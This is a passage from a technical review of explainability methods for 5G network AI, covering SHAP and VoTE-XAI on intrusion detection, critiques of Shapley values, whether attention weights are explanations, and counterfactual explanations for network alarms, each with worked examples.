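Federica Uccello and Simin Nadjm-Tehrani of Linköping University compare the two approaches in *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection*. They trained XGBoost classifiers on three datasets of simulated or testbed attacks. 5G-NIDD contains traffic floods and port scans. MSA covers attacks on the signalling between phones and 4G or 5G networks, such as those that track a phone's location or drain its battery. PFCP covers attacks on the protocol that sets up and changes data sessions in the 5G core.

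Most of the comparison used explanations of 268 alerts, all real attacks, a set small enough to check by hand. The SHAP values came from TreeSHAP, and running time was measured on a separate set of 3,600 alerts.

| | 5G-NIDD | MSA | PFCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples in the dataset | 1,215,890 | 25,160 | 7,199 |
| Features per sample | 92 | 478 | 83 |
| Features in a SHAP explanation | 20–25 | 59–90 | 16–20 |
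| Features in one VoTE-XAI explanation | 6–15 | 27–41 | 4–6 |
| Mean time, SHAP | 0.032 s | 0.034 s | 0.030 s |
| Mean time, one VoTE-XAI explanation | 0.002 s | 0.0017 s | 0.001 s |
| Time for all minimal explanations | 0.5–9 s per alert | About 17 hours per attack type | 0.6–1.8 s per alert |

VoTE-XAI's explanations were shorter than SHAP's on every dataset, partly because Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani counted every feature with a positive SHAP value, however small, to avoid picking an arbitrary threshold. An operator's screen would more likely show only the top five or ten. SHAP scores still make sense in a shortened list, but a VoTE-XAI explanation loses its guarantee if the screen omits any of its features. On the MSA data, a top-ten SHAP chart would show far fewer features than VoTE-XAI's 27 to 41.

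The paper also reports that VoTE-XAI was more stable, meaning it gave similar explanations for attacks of the same type. In 5G-NIDD, the flow sequence number appeared in every minimal explanation for seven of the eight attack types. SHAP values varied widely. For one kind of flood, the score for mean packet size ranged from 1.05 to 8.28.

One of these measures records whether a feature appears and the other records how large its score is, so they aren't equivalent. Mean packet size had a positive score in all of those flood alerts, so it would look perfectly stable on the first measure. Some of SHAP's instability would show up on either measure, though. In one PFCP attack, the destination port scored zero for some alerts and 0.46 for another.

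VoTE-XAI and SHAP also picked different features. For one type of port scan, 97 percent of VoTE-XAI's explanations included the time-to-live value of returning packets, which limits how many hops a packet can make, and 91.6 percent included the total number of bytes. SHAP gave both features a score of about zero. But VoTE-XAI missed none of SHAP's top-ranked features. The exact figures may not be reliable, because for slow-rate attacks the paper's text gives the time-to-live feature a SHAP score of 0 and one of its tables gives 0.64.

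Disagreement between SHAP and VoTE-XAI does not show that either is wrong. For example, a feature might be able to cancel an alert in only one of ten thousand input combinations. SHAP would give it a score near zero because it barely affects the average, but VoTE-XAI may have to include it because its guarantee covers every combination.

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani favour VoTE-XAI partly because several of the features that only VoTE-XAI highlighted are known signs of attack, such as the timing of the handshake that opens a connection. This shows that the explanations make sense to a security expert, but not that they are more faithful to the classifier. The classifier may have learned a cruder sign, such as the number of bytes, and SHAP would then be right to rank that feature higher.

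Both methods were fast enough for an xApp's one-second limit, at least on the test machine and with a tree-based model. VoTE-XAI's timing is for computing a single explanation. Computing every explanation produced hundreds per alert, which could help an auditor who wants to know every combination that would have triggered it. On the MSA data, the researchers stopped this search after an hour because it was taking too long, so the stability and disagreement results for that dataset are based on incomplete sets of explanations.

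Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani also examined all 37 harmless flows that the 5G-NIDD classifier wrongly flagged. Both methods attributed these false alarms to traffic volume and basic packet headers, not to the route and handshake features that appeared in explanations of real attacks. This suggests that the flows were harmless bursts resembling a flood. The researchers propose that experts could use this pattern to give such alerts lower priority.

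That proposal remains untested. The researchers already knew that the alerts were false, and they don't report how many real attacks lack the same features. An engineer who dismissed alerts on this basis could miss some of those attacks. There were also only 37 false alarms partly because the test data contained more attacks than normal traffic. That is about one false alarm per 2,600 harmless flows, and a real network carries far more harmless flows than the test.

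### The logical case against Shapley values

Starting with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva raise the more basic objection that Shapley values can mislead even when calculated exactly. They call an input relevant if it appears in at least one minimal logical explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. They expect a sound attribution to give irrelevant inputs a score of zero and never to rank them above relevant ones.

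SHAP fails this test in a small example from *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026). The model has two binary inputs, and the case to explain is the first row.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

While input 1 stays at 1, the output is 1 whatever input 2 does. Input 1 is therefore the whole logical explanation, and input 2 is irrelevant. The average output is 0.75 with neither input known, 1 with input 1 known, 1.25 with input 2 known, and 1 with both. The SHAP scores are:

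Input 1: ½ × (1 − 0.75) + ½ × (1 − 1.25) = 0

Input 2: ½ × (1.25 − 0.75) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.25

The input that determines the output gets a score of 0, because it raises the average when it enters first and lowers it by the same amount when it enters second. In a related example with three inputs, the input that determines the output again gets 0, while the irrelevant ones get 0.083 and −0.5. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in models with any number of yes-or-no inputs, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism to other kinds of model.

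Defenders of SHAP have several replies, though some came before this criticism or address it only indirectly. Chen and colleagues replied to an earlier critic, who thought that having two versions discredited the method, that each version is meaningful in its proper context. Their reply doesn't resolve this criticism, because the example treats the two inputs as independent, so both versions give 0 and 0.25.

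Another reply is that the zero is a correct average that people misread. *Null importance* (2026) points out that contributions to a Shapley value can cancel, so a score of zero doesn't mean the input contributed nothing. Sarpong and Commey add that which of two methods is correct usually depends on which mathematical properties one prefers. On this view, Huang and Marques-Silva have shown that SHAP does not measure logical relevance, which it was never designed to measure. This is a fair defence of the mathematics but less useful in a NOC, where an engineer who sees a zero beside a KPI will probably stop looking at that KPI.

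One could also object that the counterexamples are tiny and artificial. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues in response that there are a vast number of them. This establishes that the problem exists, but not how often it affects a real detector. Some alarms seem fairly safe, because cancellation requires an input that pushes the output up in some circumstances and down in others. If a detector's output can only rise as packet loss gets worse, marginal SHAP cannot give extreme packet loss an attribution score of zero through cancellation. Signals from neighbouring cells are riskier, since they may mean interference in one situation and a handover option in another.

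The critics want to keep the Shapley rule. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *On Correcting SHAP Scores*, trace the failures to v, the function that assigns a value to each set of inputs. They propose basing v on something other than the average output. For instance, v could be 1 if a set of inputs guarantees the output and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, input 1 would then get a score of 1 and input 2 a score of 0. *The Explanation Game* (2025) recommends replacing existing SHAP scores with a corrected version of this kind where rigour is essential.

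Which version of SHAP suits an alarm depends on what the engineer wants explained. Ordinary SHAP divides a score among the input features, but a score can rise without crossing the alarm threshold. The corrected version comes closer to explaining why the alarm went off, but it ignores how far the score exceeded the threshold.

### What deletion and stability tests can establish

Since the methods disagree, researchers test attributions against the model itself. In a deletion test, they remove inputs from the highest-ranked down and watch how quickly the output changes. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues measure the model's growing uncertainty:

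deletion score = 1 − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_d) / d

Here d is the number of inputs, and r_k is the share of the total rise in uncertainty reached after removing the top k inputs. Lower scores are better. If one of four inputs accounts for the whole rise, a ranking that puts it first scores 1 − 4/4 = 0, and one that puts it last scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. An insertion test instead adds the inputs back in order of rank.

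A good result on an input-removal test shows that the model is more sensitive to the top-ranked inputs than to the rest, but the result depends on how the test removes an input. A test that sets inputs to zero favors attributions that use zero as their baseline. Removing one input at a time can also mislead. If a detector raises an alarm when either A or B is high, and both are high, removing A changes nothing even though A alone would have triggered the alarm.

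Retraining a model on the top-ranked inputs, as Roshan and Zafar did, can't replace a deletion test, because the original model may have relied on other inputs.

Stability tests check whether similar cases get similar explanations. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues change the inputs slightly and divide the resulting change in the attributions by the change in the output. A high ratio means that the explanation changes a lot while the output barely changes, which would make it hard for an engineer to compare two alarms from the same cell. A low ratio isn't evidence of faithfulness, because a method that returned the same ranking for every alarm would be perfectly stable. An unstable explanation can also be accurate, because in a decision tree a tiny change in one KPI can send a case down a different branch and change the reasons for the output.

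Sparsity measures how much an explanation concentrates on a few inputs. One measure divides the sum of the scores' absolute values by the square root of the sum of their squares, and a lower result means a sparser explanation. For the two KPIs that move together, scores of 6 and 0 give 6/6 = 1, while 3 and 3 give 6/√18, or about 1.41. Scores of 0 and 6 also give 1, although they credit the KPI that the model ignores.

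Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of SHAP, and none was best on every test. The version with a zero baseline had the best average deletion score, 0.11 against 0.16 for both marginal and conditional SHAP, though the margins of error overlapped. A version that draws replacements only from cases with a chosen range of outputs was the sparsest and did best at insertion, but it was the least stable. A vendor could therefore pick whichever test favours its product. The researchers also found that good scores on these tests did not predict how useful people found the explanations.

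All of these tests assume that nobody has tampered with the attributions, but Sarpong and Commey note that people can deliberately manipulate them while hardly changing the model's predictions.

A stricter check is to test explanation methods on a model whose workings are known beforehand. If a detector uses only KPI A, an explanation of what it used must give KPI B a score of zero, even when the two are correlated. An operator could train a few such detectors on its own KPIs, with their real correlations, and count how often each method credits a KPI the detector doesn't use. Good results would not necessarily hold for a vendor's much larger model.

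## Do attention weights explain a decision?

SHAP and VoTE-XAI explain predictions by running extra calculations on a trained model. Neural networks with an attention layer already produce numbers that look like an explanation. The layer gives each input a weight and uses them all to calculate its output, so an engineer can read the weights as soon as the prediction arrives.

### How an attention layer works

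The layer first computes a score e for each input, using parameters it learned in training. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / [ exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + … + exp(e_d) ]

The weights are always positive and add up to 1. With two inputs, scores of 0.85 and 0 give weights of about 0.7 and 0.3. The layer then multiplies each input, or a list of numbers v computed from it, by its weight and adds the results:

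y = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α_d v_d

The rest of the network works from y. A transformer, the design behind most language models, repeats this step in many layers.

Attention weights are attractive mainly because, unlike KernelSHAP, they need no extra model runs or background data, which suits an xApp's one-second limit. A chart of attention weights also looks much like a SHAP chart. *AnomalyExplainer Explainable AI for LLM-based anomaly detection using BERTViz and Captum* (2025) describes a chatbot for log files that generates both kinds of explanation.

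Attention weights are part of the model, so they are post hoc only in the way people read them. *X-GRL* (Rezazadeh, Barrachina-Muñoz et al., 2023) uses the more usual post hoc approach. Its agent allocates resource blocks on a 5G testbed using a graph of network states, and a separate optimisation scores the links in the graph. Such a procedure can misdescribe the model. The model does use its attention weights, so they can't be wrong in that sense, but an engineer may be wrong to assume that a weight of 0.7 means 70 percent of the decision.

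Suppose a layer has two inputs and the model simply adds up what the layer passes on.

| Input | Value | Attention weight | Amount passed on | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First KPI | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 10% |
| Second KPI | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 90% |

The first KPI has the higher weight, but removing it would lower the sum only from 0.67 to 0.60, while removing the second would lower it to 0.07. An engineer who saw only the weights would wrongly start with the first KPI.

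Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, propose a measure that corrects for this:

contribution of input i = αᵢ × (size of vᵢ / size of y) × cos(angle between vᵢ and y)

The cosine is negative when an input opposes the overall result. In the example both cosines are 1, and the contributions are 0.7 × 0.1/0.67 = 0.10 and 0.3 × 2.0/0.67 = 0.90. Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested several measures on four language models by removing words in order of rank. Contribution weights were best at identifying the words that mattered, and raw attention weights were worst. Language models often give a large weight to the first item in a text although it adds little to the output. The researchers excluded such items from the main test, and raw weights still performed worst.

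But contribution weights describe only one layer. If the next layer multiplied the first KPI's 0.07 by 20, that KPI would matter more after all.

### The vehicular-slicing framework

*An Explainable AI Framework for Dynamic Resource Management in Vehicular Network Slicing* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds an attention layer to a reinforcement-learning agent designed for the near-real-time RIC. The agent connects vehicles to base stations and allocates resource blocks. In the simulation, five vehicles drive around one square kilometre with three base stations. Vehicles can request a low-delay service (at most 15 milliseconds), a broadband service (at least 20 megabits per second), or both. The agent loses reward whenever a service misses its target.

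The state s includes each vehicle's position, speed, expected next position and data demand, as well as channel quality and base-station load. The attention layer calculates one weight per input and multiplies each input by its weight:

α = softmax(Ws + b)

s̃ᵢ = αᵢ × sᵢ

W and b are learned parameters. The agent chooses its action from the reweighted state s̃, and the weights α serve as the explanation.

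At intervals during training, the software also estimates a Shapley value ψ for each input from randomly sampled sets of inputs. Here the value of a set of inputs is the total reward the agent can expect when it observes only those inputs. The software then rescales the weights and the Shapley values so that each group adds up to 1, and computes a penalty for the differences:

L_explain = (1/d) × Σ ( α̂ᵢ − ψ̂ᵢ )²

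L_total = L_agent + λ × L_explain

L_agent is the ordinary training loss, and λ sets how much the explanation counts. Training therefore pushes the agent towards good actions and towards weights that resemble the Shapley values. After training, the agent produces the weights without calculating Shapley values.

| | Attention with Shapley training | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Low-delay service targets met | 80.13% | 78.0% |
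| Broadband service targets met | 73.21% | 71.44% |
| Correlation between weights and effect on output | 0.3054 | 0.1708 |

The 0.1708 figure comes from an agent with attention alone. The paper doesn't specify whether the other two comparison figures come from that agent or from one without attention. Random allocation met only about a third of the targets, so all the trained agents had learned something useful. But the new method's gain is about two percentage points in a simulation with five vehicles, and it might not hold in another training run or on a busier road.

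The highest weights went to the vehicles' current and predicted positions. Sun and colleagues interpret this as the agent planning ahead to avoid service failures. That is plausible, but the positions are rescaled coordinates and, like other small inputs, a coordinate close to zero passes on almost nothing, however high its weight.

### Is the agreement independent evidence?

In this framework, the training penalises disagreement between attention weights and Shapley values, so agreement shows mainly that the training worked. Any error in the Shapley estimates would carry over into the weights. Agreement without that penalty would be encouraging, because the two come from different calculations.

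Attention weights and Shapley values also can't match completely, because an input that misleads the agent can have a negative Shapley value, while softmax never gives a negative weight. And these Shapley values measure an input's effect on reward rather than on the action. If two base stations would serve a vehicle equally well, one input might decide which of them the agent picks and still have a Shapley value near zero, which would mislead an engineer asking why the vehicle moved.

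The correlation in the table's last row is better evidence, because the training did not target it directly. Sun and colleagues changed each input, measured how much the agent's output moved, and compared that with the input's weight. The Shapley training raised the correlation from 0.17 to 0.31. Squaring these figures shows that the weights accounted for roughly 3 percent of the variation in output changes before the training and 10 percent after. The training helped, but the weights remain a poor guide to what moves the agent's output. The researchers didn't run the same test on the Shapley values, so the problem could be in the attention layer or in the values it learned to copy.

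### The dispute over attention

The main argument about attention began with models that classify text. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied recurrent networks, which read a text in order and carry information from word to word, on tasks that included judging movie reviews and finding diagnoses in hospital notes.

"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in output after deleting the word. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the average correlation with gradients ranged from −0.02 to 0.49 across the datasets for a recurrent network. For a simpler network that processed each word separately, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.79. A recurrent network mixes in information from neighbouring words before the attention layer, so the weight on one position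 doesn't measure the importance of that word alone. A traffic forecaster that mixes several hours of KPIs before its attention layer would have the same problem.

Jain and Wallace then kept the rest of the model fixed and shuffled the attention weights. The output often barely changed, even when one word had originally received a large weight. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output almost the same. For one negative movie review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 in both cases.

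The exception was patients who had diabetes. For them, changing the weights changed the output considerably, probably because a few words in the notes were enough to determine the prediction. The same may be true of an alarm that depends on one unmistakable log entry.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but objected to the rest of their argument. The model computes its attention weights with a component trained alongside its other layers. Jain and Wallace had replaced those weights by hand, separately for each text, which doesn't show that any trained model would produce the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a valid explanation need not be the only one.

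Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. In one, they replaced the learned weights with equal weights. The F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a news task, where the learned weights evidently made little difference and so could explain little. In another, they trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much the weights normally vary. The weights were stable for short review sentences but varied widely for patients without diabetes. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this variation as a reason to give less importance to Jain and Wallace's alternative weights. The variation is also a problem for operators, because retraining a detector could change its explanations without changing its alarms.

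In the third test, they trained a new model to copy the original's outputs while making its weights as different as possible. They succeeded without losing accuracy, although the new weights differed less from the original's than those Jain and Wallace had found. In the fourth test, they gave fixed weights from various sources to a simple model that processes each word without its context. The table shows this model's F1 scores.

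| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to have different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped more than equal weights on every task, so they are not arbitrary. This shows that they pick out words that are informative about the diagnosis or the review, but not that the original model's output depended on those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their results are a reason for caution for anyone looking for a single faithful explanation. An engineer deciding whether to overrule an alarm needs a faithful explanation.

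Later researchers have mostly tried to repair attention weights by adding information. One repair, attention rollout, combines the weights of all layers into a single score per input. Sarpong and Commey give the formula, in which A is a layer's table of weights and I represents information that bypasses the layer:

rollout = product over all layers of (A + I) / 2

*In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) describes how attention weights spread out in deeper layers and become hard to trace back to particular inputs. Rollout addresses this problem, but it still uses only the weights, so it would make the same mistake as before with inputs of 0.1 and 2.0. Relevance propagation for transformers avoids that mistake by also tracing the output back through the other parts of the network.

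A simpler fix is to combine each weight with its gradient. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Serrano and Smith found that this predicted better than the weights alone which words would change a decision. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites Bastings and Filippova, who ask why anyone should worry about the faithfulness of attention when other measures of importance already exist. The speed of attention is only a partial answer, because gradients are also fast and can usually be computed by anyone who can read a model's attention weights.

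### Attention in forecasting and log analysis

Papers on network forecasting often use attention to improve accuracy. *GraFSTNet* (2026) predicts mobile traffic on public datasets including Milan and Trento, with an attention module that gives each location an importance weight. Adding the module reduced forecast errors, which supports using it but doesn't show which locations determined a given forecast. *A transformer-based deep q learning approach for dynamic load balancing* (2025) goes further and interprets high weights as showing which time steps the model emphasises. It supports its claim of interpretability with plots of predicted against actual values, which show how accurate the model is but not whether the weights faithfully explain its output.

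*GraphToolbox* (2026) compared attention weights with the effect of hiding inputs, using regional electricity demand in France. In one version of the model, ten regions had the same neighbours and received nearly identical weights on every test day, so the weights couldn't distinguish one region's forecast from another's. In a version that linked only nearby regions, weights averaged over three training runs were generally larger for neighbours with larger effects, but the effect of any one neighbour remained uncertain from run to run. That uncertainty could also matter in forecasts for neighbouring cells, which have a similar structure, because an engineer usually wants to know about one particular neighbour.

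*Walk the Talk* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2025) examined four attention-based detectors of log anomalies, using logs from a supercomputer. On average, the event with the highest weight was the root cause in 13.7 percent of cases, and the top five events included it in 41.1 percent. The weights were therefore a poor guide for an engineer trying to find a fault, but these results don't measure faithfulness, because a detector may rely on a symptom rather than the root cause.

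He and colleagues removed the event with the highest attention weight and checked how the detector's confidence changed. They counted the event as supporting the result in 61.3 percent of cases. This figure is hard to interpret because they describe a rise in confidence after removal as support, while their training method rewards a fall.

Wong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Needle in the Haystack*, build a removal test into training. Their detector raises an alarm for a window of log entries and uses attention to point to the entries responsible. Training penalizes the detector if blanking the top entry doesn't lower the alarm probability enough. The researchers compared detectors trained with and without this penalty on three public datasets.

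| Dataset | Blanking the top entry lowers the alarm: without penalty | With penalty | Anomalous entries found in the top three: without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGL | 4.6% | 97.3% | 25% | 35% |
| Spirit | 1.0% | 96.6% | 60% | 78% |
| ZooKeeper | 1.3% | 99.6% | 87% | 89% |

The last two columns show the number of anomalous entries found as a share of the most that three choices could find. This measure is more independent than the removal test because the detector was not trained on labels for individual entries. It improved much less than the removal results. On BGL, the detector passed the removal test almost every time but missed about two thirds of the anomalous entries it could have found.

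The ZooKeeper results show the opposite problem. Even without the penalty, attention found 87 percent of the anomalous entries, yet blanking the entry with the highest weight almost never lowered the alarm enough to pass the removal test. Other anomalous entries in the window may have kept the alarm on, so failing the test doesn't prove that the weights highlight the wrong entries.

Training on a removal test can change the model itself, making it depend more on its top-weighted input. But the detector could also avoid the penalty by learning to lower its alarm probability whenever an entry is blank. Blanking a random entry for comparison would help detect this shortcut, but Wong and colleagues do not report doing so.

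## What do counterfactual explanations tell an engineer?

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the model's output. For an alarm, it shows how far an input would have to move before the alarm stopped, whereas attribution scores and attention weights only rank the inputs behind it. The explanation reads like advice, but an engineer would have to make the change in the network, and the software worked it out on the model.

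### Finding the smallest change

*AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* describes how an xApp can use delay forecasts to reallocate resource blocks before a slice misses its target. Suppose that a model predicts such violations with this invented score:

z = 0.05 × load − 0.10 × blocks + 0.5

Load is the traffic that users want to send, in megabits per second, and blocks is the number of resource blocks the slice has. The model predicts a violation when z is above 0. Tonight the load is 80 and the slice has 30 blocks:

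z = 4.0 − 3.0 + 0.5 = 1.5

Either adding 15 blocks or cutting the load by 30 brings z down to 0. The engineer controls only the number of blocks. The load depends on what users do, and turning their traffic away would hurt the customers whom the service agreement protects.

Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turn the search for such changes into an optimisation. Given a model f, an input x and a desired output y′, the software looks for the new input x′ that minimises:

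λ × ( f(x′) − y′ )² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the desired output, and d is the distance from the original input. The software solves for x′, raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. The suggested distance is:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, a measure of how much that input usually varies. Adding up absolute changes favours answers that alter only a few inputs. With unweighted straight-line distance, the nearest answer in the example would add 12 blocks and reduce load by 6, which is harder to act on.

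Dividing by the usual variation can favour impractical changes. If the MAD is 20 for load and 5 for blocks, cutting the load by 30 gives a distance of 30/20 = 1.5, while adding 15 blocks gives 15/5 = 3. The search would select the load cut, which the engineer can't make. This distance measures how unusual a change is in the data, which has little to do with how hard it is to carry out. Wachter and colleagues present it as a sensible first choice that each application should refine.

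The fix is to hold the load at 80 and let the search change only the blocks. With λ = 1, the search adds 5 blocks and leaves z at 1.0. With λ = 10, it adds 14 and leaves z at 0.1. With λ = 100, it adds 14.9, which the engineer would round up to 15.

Even adding 15 blocks would leave the slice exactly on the threshold, so a rise in load from 80 to 81 would bring the predicted violation back. Adding 20 would allow the load to reach 90. *CounterNet* (2021) describes the general trade-off between keeping a change small and making sure it produces the desired output.

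### Choosing among many valid answers

Sixteen whole-number combinations of extra blocks and reduced load bring z to exactly 0, and many more bring it below 0. *Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) calls having many valid counterfactuals the Rashomon effect and notes that it is unclear which ones, or how many, a user should see.

A common reply is to show several that differ from one another. DiCE, short for Diverse Counterfactual Explanations, is a method that Mothilal and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*. It searches for k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ at once. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) writes out the quantity it minimises:

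(1/k) Σ yloss( f(cᵢ), y ) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ × diversity(c₁, …, cₖ)

The yloss term is large when a counterfactual misses the desired output y, and the dist term keeps each counterfactual close to the original input x. The diversity term is zero if two counterfactuals are identical and grows as they move apart. For the slice, DiCE might return three counterfactuals, one with 15 more blocks, one with load lower by 30, and one with 10 more blocks and load lower by 10.

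Wachter and colleagues had also recommended offering several counterfactuals, because a single one might depend on something the person can't change. But the diversity term favours counterfactuals that differ from one another, whether or not anyone could make the changes they describe. It also leaves an engineer who has two minutes with three options to compare. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) uses expert knowledge to help select the counterfactuals, and *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users* (2024) uses a language model to explain the whole set. In a NOC, it may be enough to discard the changes outside the engineer's control and list the rest by cost.

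A short list can also mislead by omitting inputs that affect the score. The suggestion to add 15 blocks leaves load unchanged, although load contributes 4.0 to the score. Wachter and colleagues warn against treating an input as irrelevant just because a counterfactual doesn't change it.

### What makes a suggestion usable

The software must distinguish inputs that are settings from those that are measurements. An engineer can set the number of blocks but can't directly halve the length of a buffer. To shorten the buffer, the engineer has to change something else, and even discarding packets would have that effect. A counterfactual that specifies only a shorter buffer therefore omits the hard part, which is how to shorten it.

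The changed values also have to be possible together. Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual as one that changes some variables and holds all others constant, but changing one network KPI usually changes others. More blocks usually mean higher throughput and shorter queues, so an input with more blocks and the same queue may describe a state that the network never enters. Wachter and colleagues consider coming from a "possible world" at least as important for a counterfactual as being close to the original.

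Judging a repair includes checking its effect on other slices. Suppose the 15 blocks have to come from a second slice, which has 40 blocks and a load of 60 and is scored by the same formula. Its score is now 3.0 − 4.0 + 0.5 = −0.5. After giving up 15 blocks it would be 3.0 − 2.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, so the repair would move the predicted violation from one slice to the other. The second slice can spare only 5 blocks, which would bring its score to 0.

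No division of blocks between the two slices works. Moving a block lowers one score by 0.10 and raises the other by 0.10, so the scores always add up to 1.0 and can't both be 0 or less. A search run on one slice at a time would miss this. If the software also applied a limit on the cell's total blocks, it would find no solution, and the engineer would learn that the cell needs more capacity or less traffic.

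### Counterfactuals for intrusion alerts

For a security alert, a counterfactual is a similar traffic flow that the classifier would have labelled normal. *Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection* (Galwaduge and Samarabandu, 2025) compares several ways of generating such flows on three public datasets. The paper's own method adds random noise to the attack record and removes it step by step, steering each step towards a normal label and towards the original values. A faster version uses 250 steps instead of 2,500.

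The table compares this faster version with DiCE on 1,000 attacks from each dataset, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Features | Attacks with a valid counterfactual, DiCE | Attacks with a valid counterfactual, new method | Features changed, DiCE | Features changed, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 34 | 99% | 100% | 33.2 | 17.9 |
| CIC-DDoS-2019 | 32 | 4% | 99% | 3.8 | 16.3 |
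| CIC-IDS-2017 | 49 | 100% | 100% | 3.6 | 30.7 |

The new method was reliable and took 0.5 to 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.1 to 35.9 seconds for DiCE. But its counterfactuals changed about half of the features or more, so few analysts would recognise them as small changes. On CIC-IDS-2017, DiCE was just as reliable and changed fewer than four features, but it was slow. Wachter and colleagues' method found no valid counterfactuals on any dataset. This is odd because the method is meant to keep raising λ until the output changes. The settings of the toolkit that Galwaduge and Samarabandu used may be the cause.

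Some of the published counterfactuals describe impossible flows. The original attack consisted of two packets of 581 bytes. In two of the five counterfactuals, the flow has one packet, a longest packet of 0 bytes and a total length of 77,926 bytes. The new method scored well for how closely its counterfactuals resemble real data, so a good average score doesn't rule out impossible individual counterfactuals.

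The attacker decides what to send, so the analyst cannot bring about the flow a counterfactual describes, even if that flow is possible. Galwaduge and Samarabandu therefore converted the counterfactuals into filtering rules. They kept one type of attack out of the training data, generated counterfactuals for it, and trained a decision tree to separate the attacks from the counterfactuals. The tree's branches give ranges of values, such as a header length of at most 205, that could serve as filters.

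The abstract describes these rules as effective at filtering attacks, but the paper later states that it did not evaluate the filtering. The rules separate attacks from artificial normal flows, so an operator would still need to know how much real customer traffic they block.

Poinkar and Kazi (2026), in *An Explainable AI-Based Alert Triage Framework for Security Operations Centres*, use shorter counterfactuals. Their software changes fewer than five features and follows hand-written rules about what network protocols allow. It then fills in a sentence stating which value would have put the alert in a less severe class. The search took 1.2 seconds on average and more than 4.1 seconds for one alert in twenty. That is too slow for an xApp but acceptable for someone reading a queue of alerts.

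The reported gain in detection accuracy is less convincing. The paper's text attributes 1.27 percent of the score to the counterfactual module, but the results table shows that adding the module raised F1 by 0.27 points. A module that only explains alerts shouldn't change the classifier's accuracy.

Both studies queried the model, and Poinkar and Kazi also showed their counterfactuals to 24 security analysts, but neither team applied a suggested change to a network. Both used public benchmark data, which is typical of the alert screening research that *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* reviews.

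An attacker who obtained counterfactual explanations for security alerts would learn how to alter an attack so that it raised no alarm. Wachter and colleagues point out that an adversarial perturbation, a small change designed to fool a classifier, is essentially a counterfactual.

### Why a changed prediction may not repair the network

Suppose the slice in the example is slow because of a congested link between the base station and the core, and the model has no input for that link. Adding 15 blocks would bring z to 0 and remove the predicted violation, so the counterfactual would be correct about the model. But it would not help the customer, because packets would cross the radio faster and then wait at the congested link.

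The weights can also be misleading because the model learned them from past data. If the operator usually gave extra blocks to slices whose users had good reception, the weight for blocks may reflect an improvement that came from the reception. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not rely on knowledge of cause and effect. *Causal Intervention Sequence Analysis for Fault Tracking in Radio Access Networks* tries to supply some of that knowledge by learning the order of events that leads to a violation, though its tests were simulations.

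Terra, Inam and colleagues (2022) tested counterfactuals beyond the model in *Using Counterfactuals to Proactively Solve Service Level Agreement Violations in 5G Networks*. They predicted violations on network slices and generated changed inputs that would avoid them. They first fed these inputs back to the model, then converted them into settings and measured the result in what they call the real network. Violations fell by up to 98 percent.

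The figure is a best case and probably comes from an emulator, software that reproduces a network's behaviour. Terra's doctoral thesis describes what appears to be the same work in an emulated network. The suggested changes were to the traffic configuration, which researchers control fully in an emulator but an operator controls only in part. Terra notes that the method needs a separate step to turn explanations into actions. An operator would also want to know how much it could achieve with a simple rule, such as adding blocks whenever the model predicts a violation.

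For radio configuration, Terra's thesis studies reinforcement-learning agents that tilt antennas. It also combines counterfactuals with written explanations of an agent's policy. Explaining an agent could also lead to replacing its action with another.

### Asking about the network instead of the model

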